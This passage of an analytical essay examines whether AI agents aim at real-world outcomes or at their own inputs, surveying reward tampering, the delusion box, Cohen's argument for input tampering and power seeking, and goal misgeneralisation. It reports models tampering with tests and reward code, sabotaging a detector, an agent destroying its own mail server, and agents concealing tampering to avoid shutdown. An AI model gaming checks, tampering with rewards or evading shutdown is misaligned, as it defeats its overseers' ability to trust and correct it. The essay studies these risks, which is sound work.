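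Many teleosemanticists accept that the swampman would have no thoughts at first, and Butlin, citing Millikan, agrees that the copy would not initially be an agent. Teleosemanticists can also argue that being good at recognising thoughts does not make people experts on what thoughts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to water, which people could recognise long before anyone knew its chemistry. Just as a liquid might look and taste like water but be something else, a creature might seem to think without thinking. Teleosemanticists can also say that the copy would soon acquire content, because its states would get functions as it learned from what happened to it. On the causal-historical view, a single sentence about paperclips might be enough, as it was for Luke.

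These are reasonable defences of a theory of content, but none of them changes what the copy does. Dretske's view helps explain why. He thought the link between a state and red pellets explains how the bird came to peck in that state. But the bird pecks at this moment because of the state itself and the connections that learning left behind. The chance copy has the same connections and differs only in how it got them.

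That explanation still helps us predict real systems, because they don't appear by chance. Butlin discusses a much more realistic case than the swampman, a network that learns to imitate a reinforcement learning system from records of what it did. He argues that only the original has goals, although the two may behave identically in every situation the records cover. If the original disabled heat alarms, the imitator would too.

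The original and the imitator have different histories, which gives some reason to expect them to behave differently when the factory installs a new kind of alarm. The original may have learned that alarms reduce output, while the imitator may have learned only which command to send when the old alarm went off. The imitator might therefore leave the new alarm alone, though it might have learned enough of the pattern to disable that one too.

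## Would an ungrounded agent aim at the world or at its own inputs?

Suppose the owner of the paperclip factory trains the model by reinforcement learning, giving it one point for every paperclip the sensor counts. As long as the sensor works, the points reward a higher reading just as much as more paperclips, so the model could end up with either of two goals. A *distal goal* is about things in the world, such as paperclips. A *proximal goal* is about the system's own inputs or reward signal, such as the reading. The two goals lead to different behavior only if the model finds a way to raise the reading without making paperclips, for example by asking the technician to run the same tray past the sensor twice.

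An embodiment critic might expect a system without a body to end up with the proximal goal, aimed at its own inputs, since those are all it has ever dealt with. If that happened, the critic would be right that the system has no goal about paperclips, but would still have to show that such a system is harmless.

### Bacteria and magnets

Philosophers call this the *distality problem*. Fred Dretske illustrated it in *Misrepresentation* (1986) with bacteria whose tiny internal magnets align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down into the ground, so bacteria that follow it swim downwards, away from the oxygen in surface water, which harms them. If someone holds a bar magnet near them the wrong way round, they swim up into the oxygen and may die.

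As with the frog that snaps at pellets, the state of the magnets could be about the oxygen-free water the bacteria need, or only about the direction of the local magnetic field, which they detect. Their behaviour fits both descriptions, as the model's behaviour fits both goals.

Dretske thought the problem was easier for an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ways to detect it. Then no single input is present every time, and the inputs have only the thing itself in common. The factory's owner could try something similar by putting a scale under the warehouse pallets and giving the system the customers' invoices. Running a tray past the sensor twice would make the sensor count it twice but wouldn't add any weight to the scale.

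Having the count, the weight and the invoices should help the model form accurate beliefs about how many paperclips there are. They help less with the model's goal, because the owner has to combine them into one number before they can affect training. That number is present every time the model is trained, so the model could still be aiming at it.

### Diamonds

People who worry about AI risk have raised this difficulty themselves. Yudkowsky's *diamond maximiser* problem is to write a program that, with unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because it is easy to define (carbon atoms each bonded to four others), so nobody has to specify what people value. The remaining difficulty is connecting the definition to the world. A program rewarded for camera images of diamonds might put a picture of one in front of the camera. If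 the programmer instead defines the goal in terms of atoms, the program may later discover that atoms consist of smaller parts, and it would then have to work out which arrangements of those parts count as carbon.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky claimed that nobody knows how to use inputs and rewards to point a system's goals at particular things in its environment. This sounds a lot like the embodiment argument, but Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, denied in an online exchange that it means an AI could not aim at paperclips. He expected an advanced system to know that physical objects exist, and thought it could well have some final goal about them. In his view, developers lack a way to choose which goal. Bensinger wrote that if they could build an AI that they knew would maximise paperclips and nothing else, they would probably have solved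 most of the problem of controlling what AI systems aim at.

Bensinger also admitted that he did not know how anyone could be confident of giving a system any final goal about the world. His clarification therefore shows that Yudkowsky's claim allows for distal goals, but it gives no reason to expect them rather than proximal ones.

### The delusion box

According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had also argued that an agent called AIXI would find ways to control its own reward signal. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

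Ring and Orseau made the idea more precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by giving agents like AIXI a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They compared four agents that maximise different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Its reward signal | Yes, to set the reward permanently to 1, the maximum |
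| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Yes, if faking the observations is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Yes, to make its inputs easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, since made-up inputs teach it nothing |

They calculated how sure the reinforcement-learning agent has to be that the box exists. Let *P* be that probability, and *r* the average reward the agent expects from honest work if there is a box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the agent gets the full reward of 1 if the box exists. Honest work is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), which assumes that it earns the full reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), and possibly at a lower *P*. The formula gives about 83% when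 *r* is 0.8 and about 67% when *r* is 0.5.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best design, because it alone would behave as its designers intended. Such an agent could still be unsafe even when behaving as intended, since it might take the factory apart to learn how it works.

Bill Hibbard proposed a different design in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward directly, as rats did through electrodes in their brains in a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner.) His agent judges outcomes by its model of the world instead of by its inputs. If the model is accurate, running a tray past the sensor twice does not raise the agent's estimate of how many paperclips exist, so it has no reason to do it. An agent with an inaccurate model could still go wrong, but Hibbard replies that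 it has simpler problems, just as he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

This design seems promising, but someone must find the part of a learned model that represents paperclips, which is the diamond problem again. The designer also cannot just declare that the reward depends on the real paperclips and leave the agent to work out the rest. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that when rewards depend on states the agent cannot observe, the learning problem is in general unsolvable, even if the agent can never make an irreversible mistake.

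A more limited remedy protects the rule for awarding points. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* suggests that an agent should judge every plan by its current reward function. A plan to rewrite the function so that it gives points for nothing would then score badly, because the current function gives no points for that. In the factory, this would stop the model from editing the scoring program, but not from fooling the sensor that supplies the program's numbers.

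### A piece of paper in front of a camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would experiment and settle on the proximal goal. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter explain this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw.

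The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward must match the paper, because it physically passes through the camera. The agent learns this and will then try to control what the camera sees, however well the box judges the world.

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

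1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands the value of finding out.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its possible actions include some way of gaining enough power to secure its reward.
6. If it can win a contest against less capable opponents such as people, it probably will.

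Cohen does not claim that these always hold. He expects the third to fail for a program that only plays chess. "I get a reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than "there is a planet with a computer on it that checks whether I have won", so the program would never test the second hypothesis.

But an agent that already has a detailed model of cameras, computers and wires needs to add little to that model to represent the hypothesis that its reward depends on the camera. So on Cohen's account, an agent becomes more likely to consider tampering as it learns more about the physical world, which is nearly the opposite of what the embodiment critic expected. A system that knew nothing about sensors could hardly plan to fool one, though it might find a working trick by chance.

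An interviewer asked whether people could solve the problem by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt the hypothesis that reward depends on the camera *except* when someone says otherwise. But he thought enough exceptions might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and he wanted researchers to look into it.

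### When is a test worth its cost?

An invented example with the factory shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its reward depends only on the sensor reading, and a 50% chance that it depends on real paperclips. Honest work pays 0.8 either way. Tampering with the sensor pays 1 if only the reading counts and nothing otherwise. A test that settles the question costs 0.05. The agent has three options:

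- **Tamper without testing:** 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.
- **Work honestly:** 0.8.
- **Test first, then do whatever pays better:** 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.85.

The agent does best by testing before it decides whether to tamper, even though tampering without testing would be its worst choice. If Cohen and colleagues are right about the test's result, the agent will then tamper.

Small changes in the numbers can make honest work the better choice. If the agent gives the reading hypothesis only a 10% chance, testing first is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.77, which is less than the 0.8 from honest work. With these payoffs, testing is worthwhile only if that chance is above 25%. Honest work is also better if the chance stays at 50% but the penalty for testing is more than 0.1, perhaps because the owner watches the sensor closely and would switch the agent off. The example doesn't establish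 which numbers are realistic, but it shows that an agent may work honestly for years only because it has not yet found a test with a low enough penalty.

### Would it just sit there?

If the agent has taken control of the reading, an optimist could say that it has everything it was aiming for and no reason to do anything else. The owner would notice that the warehouse was empty and fix the sensor. On this view, an agent that aims at its own inputs is useless rather than dangerous.

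This may describe an agent that cares only about its next few rewards well. Even then, a useless agent can cause harm if people depend on it. An agent that showed itself a steady picture of a cool, busy factory would not respond to a fire. Ring and Orseau note that their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves this way because they must replace their observations with invented ones. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace its reward, so it can go on observing the rest of the world. Unlike a person addicted to drugs, it also keeps its ability to reason.

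An agent that counts rewards far into the future also stands to lose control of the signal. Ring and Orseau examined a case where the environment can overwrite the agent's program and turn it into a "simpleton", which always does the same thing and gets no reward. While its program is intact, the agent can use the box to give itself the maximum reward. It therefore gets the maximum exactly when its program survives, so its best course of action is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. They proved this only for a simplified case and an agent with full knowledge of its environment, though they expected it to apply more widely.

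The further ahead an agent plans, the more reason it has to protect its reward signal. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people will cut off the signal, so that it lasts 100 years on average. If an agent that adds up all its future rewards can reduce that chance to 0.1%, the signal will last 1,000 years on average and the agent can expect ten times as much reward. For an agent that cares only about tomorrow, the same precaution lowers the chance of losing the signal from about 0.003% to 0.0003%, which is hardly worth any effort.

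Cohen and Hutter argue that a far-sighted agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, and would leave us none for growing food. In the interview, Cohen adds that such an agent would have a reason not to tamper openly while people could still shut it down. If so, the owner might never see the harmless early stage in which she could fix the sensor.

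The extreme conclusion depends heavily on the last two assumptions. Building a fortress around a camera takes a lot of physical skill, or helpers who have it, and an embodiment critic can reasonably doubt that the agent would have either. The argument also assumes that the agent never considers its reward safe enough, but real systems might stop long before they had made every small reduction in risk.

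Still, it identifies a gap in the embodiment argument. An agent with no final goal about paperclips, people or power stations can act on all of them to protect its inputs.

### Does rewarding a system make it seek reward?

Alexander Turner, who led the work on why optimal policies keep options open, thinks arguments like Cohen's start from a mistake. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes a network without necessarily becoming its goal.

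Turner gives the example of an AI that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press makes the network more likely to repeat what it has just done in similar situations. Its internal processes were presumably dealing with trash and cans at that point, so training strengthens those processes. If the AI later discovers that the button causes these changes, Turner sees no reason for it to start trying to get the button pressed, because it has never acted for that purpose. It even has a reason not to press the button itself, because that could turn it into a system that cares about the button and leaves the trash on the floor.

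Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He points out that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but most of us do not spend our lives trying to do that.

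This is a strong objection to assuming that every trained system seeks reward. It also suggests how a system without a body could acquire a distal goal, if training happened to strengthen processes that track things in the world. But the same reasoning allows for a proximal goal, because when the factory model earns a point, its internal processes may have been tracking the hourly count in its input text more than the paperclips.

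Turner also limits his claim mainly to training methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without a separate model for planning. He expects many agents to care about reward to some degree, and thinks that training on very different tasks could strengthen reward-seeking, since reward may be the main thing those tasks have in common. He had not analysed what happens when developers start with a language model. Developers usually build today's agents that way and train them on many kinds of tasks, and the agents' training data includes a great deal about how AI systems are trained.

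Cohen answers that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games cannot succeed unless it treats some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It could then tamper with that observation. He also thinks evolution is a poor comparison, because it is slow and can only test people in situations that really occur, whereas developers can train a system on imagined ones.

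Cohen and Turner disagree less than they seem to. Cohen says "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same program, which has an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis. Turner in effect expects training to create such a bias, while Cohen expects it to be too weak in an agent that can handle new tasks. Researchers can test this by separating the task from the reward signal and seeing which one a system follows.

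### Language models that cheat on tests

Coding tasks make such experiments easy because a program usually scores the model's work. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the model's developers did not intend.

METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could read the scoring program in the research tasks. When asked to write a faster program, for instance, it looked up the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, and interfered with the timing.

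*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the task from the signal more cleanly. It altered the tests for coding problems to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring what the user had asked for. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Changing the wording of the instructions greatly changed how often models passed this way, which suggests that they did not have a fixed goal of passing tests no matter what.

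These models were following the test result, which is closer to their own inputs than working software is, but is still not the reward itself. An earlier paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model would tamper with its reward directly. The model trained first on tasks that rewarded flattery, then on tasks that rewarded small deceptions, such as ticking off unfinished work on a checklist. It then got access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. Even after this training, it rewrote the code to increase its reward in only 45 of 32,768 attempts, about one in 730. In seven of these, it also changed the tests that might have exposed the tampering. A similar model without the earlier training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts.

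Learning to cheat can also affect behaviour unrelated to scores. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that models that learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks went on to sabotage code and pretend to share their developers' aims. The researchers had given one model documents describing the tricks before training it on real coding tasks from Anthropic. When they later asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts. A goal of getting high scores could explain the sabotage attempts, since a better detector would make cheating harder, but so could a more general tendency to misbehave.

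In the most serious example from 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents put most of their effort into the scoring system, but we can't tell from a single incident how often this happens.

In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that such cases don't refute his original claim, which was not about models exploiting badly specified tasks. He had defined a reward-seeker as a system that would reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward, and a model that tampers with a test may still be trying to complete some task. A commenter on the post suggests that o3 aims to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with tests, but would not seize control of its reward if it could. The commenter adds that a stronger tendency of this kind could make training unsafe for much the same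 reasons as reward-seeking.

The evidence so far fits this middle position best. Turner's distinction matters to developers, because they would have a strong reason to guard the computer that stores the reward if a system sought the reward itself. It matters less to most users, because after training there is often no reward signal left to seize, but there are still tests, counters and customer ratings that a model could manipulate. If the factory model learned during training to make such readings go up, it may fool the sensor even if it has no interest in reward, and the owner will find out when a customer receives an empty box.

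## If it is unclear what an AI is aiming at, is it safer?

When the factory model fools the sensor, its owner may not be able to tell whether it was aiming at a high reading, at paperclips with a poor understanding of where they come from, or at nothing definite. An embodiment critic could find this reassuring, because if nothing firmly connects the model's states to things in the world, there may be no particular outcome it would pursue over human objections.

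An AI's goal can be unclear in several ways, which have different consequences. A goal is *indeterminate* if no fact about the system settles which of two or more goals it has. For example, if a model was trained only on good paperclips, there may be nothing in its network that determines whether clips too bent to hold paper count. A goal is *alien* if it is definite but matches no human concept, such as a pattern of wire, orders and shifts that no English phrase describes. A goal is *unstable* if it varies from run to run. Given the same instruction, for example, the model might maximise output on Monday and try to keep the alarms quiet on Tuesday.

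### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

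Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from a failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck on the way. Their agent kept its skills in the new levels and still got past the obstacles, but it used those skills for something its developers had not intended. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

"Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. If the developers had put the coin out of the agent's path in one level out of 50, an agent that always ran to the end would have earned 2% less than one that looked for the coin, and training would have slightly favoured looking for the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the error became rarer as the training levels became more varied. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over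 the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Moving the coin during training was an easy fix once somebody had thought of it. But in a factory, thousands of things stay the same throughout training, and developers can't vary them all. A different training method may also help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trained by another method kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there, and learned to go for the coin.

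The standard agent's goal was partly determinate. Nobody knew before the test what it would do, but its network already disposed it to run right, and the test showed this. It is still unclear whether it was trying to reach the wall, keep moving right, or get to wherever levels usually end. If no possible test would distinguish these goals, or if the result would depend on trivial details such as the colour of the wall, then there is arguably no fact about which one it had. On a theory that a goal's content depends on training, the goal is even less determinate, because training rewarded reaching the coin and reaching the wall equally.

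An unclear aim gives little protection when all the candidate goals lead to the same action. The factory model may be aiming at paperclips, sensor readings or good customer ratings, but ordering wire and staying switched on would help with any of them. The argument for instrumental convergence therefore holds even when the final goal is quite indeterminate. When the candidate goals lead to different actions, the indeterminacy makes the model harder to predict.

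### When the goal drops out of the world model

A goal can also start out clear and become indeterminate as the system learns. In the 18th century, many chemists believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose a patron had ordered one of them to collect as much phlogiston as possible, and the chemist then learned from modern chemistry that it doesn't exist. He could collect hydrogen, which some of his colleagues had taken to be phlogiston. He could collect nitrogen, because they had called air that was mostly nitrogen "phlogisticated". Or he could give up. The order doesn't determine which of these he should do.

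An agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions using an *ontology*, a model of what its environment contains. If its goal refers to things in that model and the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc (2011) called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goal, and de Blanc argued that it needs a well-defined procedure for doing so.

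A program with an explicitly written goal might stop in such a crisis, but a system that stopped whenever it learned something important would be of little use to its owner. A trained network has no written goal that could become undefined, so it would more probably go on to pursue some successor to its old goal that nobody had chosen. Tests from before the change would be a poor guide to that successor, because they were run on a system that represented the world differently.

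### A definite goal that people have no words for

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever imagine people asking an AI why lifespans in their community are falling. The AI sifts medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. Its examples of this factor are some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. It may have found a disease that nobody has named yet, or something that fits none of our categories, in which case people would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for.

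Fluent English doesn't rule this out. Cappelen and Dever argue that when a system prints "Lucie is high risk", showing that the output means that Lucie is high risk requires a controversial theory of meaning. The system could be using our words with meanings of its own.

They apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. The rule uses human concepts, so people cannot give exactly that rule to a system that has no concept of injury or harm, however carefully they phrase it. In their view, anyone working on aligning an AI's goals with ours first has to settle whether the AI's contents are alien.

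Cappelen and Dever do not conclude that people should abandon the rule. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but anyone can get from one to the other. Similarly, people might find a concept in the system that is suitably related to injury by checking whether facts about human flourishing help determine what the concept means.

A concept that nearly matches ours could still lead to serious harm. Suppose the factory model's closest concept to "injury" covers whatever leads to an accident report. The two usually coincide. But the technician may slowly lose her hearing beside a faster machine without filing a report, and the model could "prevent" an injury by persuading her not to file one. This is a mild case because the model's concept can be explained in a sentence of English. If the concept were more alien, people might not be able to describe the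 mismatch even after it had hurt someone.

### What interpretation can settle

*Interpretationism* gives a philosophical reason to doubt that the contents of a chatbot's beliefs and desires could be very alien. This view, a relative of Dennett's intentional stance, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that on this view beliefs and desires need not correspond to anything in particular inside the system.

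The view gives fairly ordinary answers when applied to ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT warns a user about a loose ladder, asks about allergies before suggesting a recipe, and declines to help poison a neighbour. A good explanation is that it wants to be useful without getting anyone hurt, in the usual sense of "hurt". If an alien concept would lead to the same behaviour in every possible case, an interpretationist would see no reason to attribute that concept instead. If it would lead to different behaviour, people could look for the cases where the ordinary explanation gives wrong predictions.

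Philosophers who want more than good predictions can also look inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey several theories of representation and argue that language models satisfy key conditions in them. They treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate matter, which seems right, because a model could represent injury well without being disposed to avoid it.

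Interpretationism is a good reply to the claim that an AI could never share our concept of injury, especially if the AI was trained on an immense record of how people use the word. It helps less with safety, since anyone who had watched the CoinRun agent only on its training levels would have said it wanted the coin.

### The hot mess

Instability has attracted the most experimental work. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions further no goal at all. They divided a model's error into two parts:

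error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* measures how far the average result is from the right one, and *variance* measures how much the results differ from run to run. Suppose a heater should be at 180 degrees, and four controllers each set it many times.

| Settings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 190 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 170 or 190, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
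| 180 or 200, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 179 or 181, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column *error-incoherence*. They adapted the calculation to multiple-choice answers and software tests, and usually asked each model the same question at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, so the results describe systems from 2025.

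The clearest finding was that variance made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

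Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected statistically. For the third controller in the table, averaging ten settings would cut the variance from 100 to 10 but leave the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo each attempt and then act on the average.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In a summary of the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This conclusion doesn't cover goals that developers train into a system by mistake, so they recommend more work on reward hacking.

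### What the critics said

In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the share of a system's error that is random doesn't show how large the error is. For example, the fourth controller in the table is completely "incoherent" by this measure, yet it is by far the best of the four. A superintelligent system could likewise make very few errors, nearly all of them random, and be entirely capable of taking over.

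Two of the researchers replied under the post. One agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The other defended the main result. If such a system pursued a goal it had not been trained to pursue, he expected that goal to differ between copies and over time.

That last step seems doubtful. The measure records how much outcomes vary, and outcomes can vary either because a system's goal is unstable or because it pursues a stable goal unreliably. Someone who blunders unpredictably at chess, for example, still wants to win every game. Only an unstable goal would support the researcher's prediction.

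*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a longer chain can plausibly lead to more. The greater variety would then come from the question and would not be evidence about the model.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that inconsistent errors have three causes. The model may lose track of something it read much earlier, never look for information it needs, or have all the relevant information available and still choose badly. It predicts that forgetting is the main cause, and proposes testing this by restoring the lost information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears.

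In a newer study, *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) note that a perfectly coherent system may answer a question differently each time because the question is ambiguous or because the system has no preference. To try to exclude these causes, they wrote 175 short, clear questions that were high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, such as whether to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once.

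Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including recent ones, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A model trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. Another model, trained on material that matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. Researchers often use models like these to stand in for dangerous AI in experiments, but Graham and colleagues doubt that they can show how a coherent misaligned system would behave.

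Graham and colleagues also dispute the claim that larger models become less coherent, and report that most conventional measures show the opposite trend in Hägele and colleagues' own data. But they tested the models on short questions, without tools. Models could hold steady positions in conversation and still become incoherent during a task of several hundred steps.

### Which harms become less likely?

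Suppose that gaining control of the factory would take 20 separate runs of the model, all working towards the same goal. If each run has a 90% chance of pursuing that goal, the chance that all 20 do is about 12%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about one in a million. An unstable goal therefore protects against harms that take sustained effort, such as the gradual accumulation of power in the standard argument.

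An unclear aim does nothing to prevent harms that take only one bad run. If one run in 1,000 issues a disastrous command, and a factory runs the model 1,000 times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Testing may not reveal the problem either. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 tests, whereas a failure that always occurs in a given situation appears the first time someone tests that situation.

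These figures assume that the runs are independent, which makes instability look more protective than it may be. Agents can leave notes for later runs or recruit one another, as they did on the message board before the Hugging Face break-in. High capability can also make up for low coherence. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the theory in 2023, suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently would then have an effective capability of 30, compared with 18 for a system with a capability of 20 that applies 90%.

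Indeterminate and alien goals affect these harms differently.

| Harm | Indeterminate goal | Alien goal | Unstable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long campaign for power | Little protection if every candidate goal favours power | No protection | Less likely |
| A single destructive action | Hard to foresee where the candidates disagree | Hard to forbid in words | Possible in any run, and easy to miss in tests |
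| Steady damage from a wrong target | Hidden until the candidates come apart | Hard to recognise or describe | Less likely to build up |

An alien goal can be as stable as any other, so it gives no protection against a long campaign. A system could work for years towards something nobody understood, and people would find it harder to correct because they could not say what was wrong with its aim. The critic's reassurance therefore depends mostly on the goal being unstable, and a lack of grounding does not obviously make it so. For example, a thermostat has a stable goal, though it has about as little grasp of the world as anything with a functional goal.

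*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had entrusted to it. It could have asked that person to change their password instead. It apparently didn't recognise that its owner would also lose the use of the server. The agent didn't need a lasting ambition to cause this one-off harm, and a backup would have limited the damage whatever it was aiming at.
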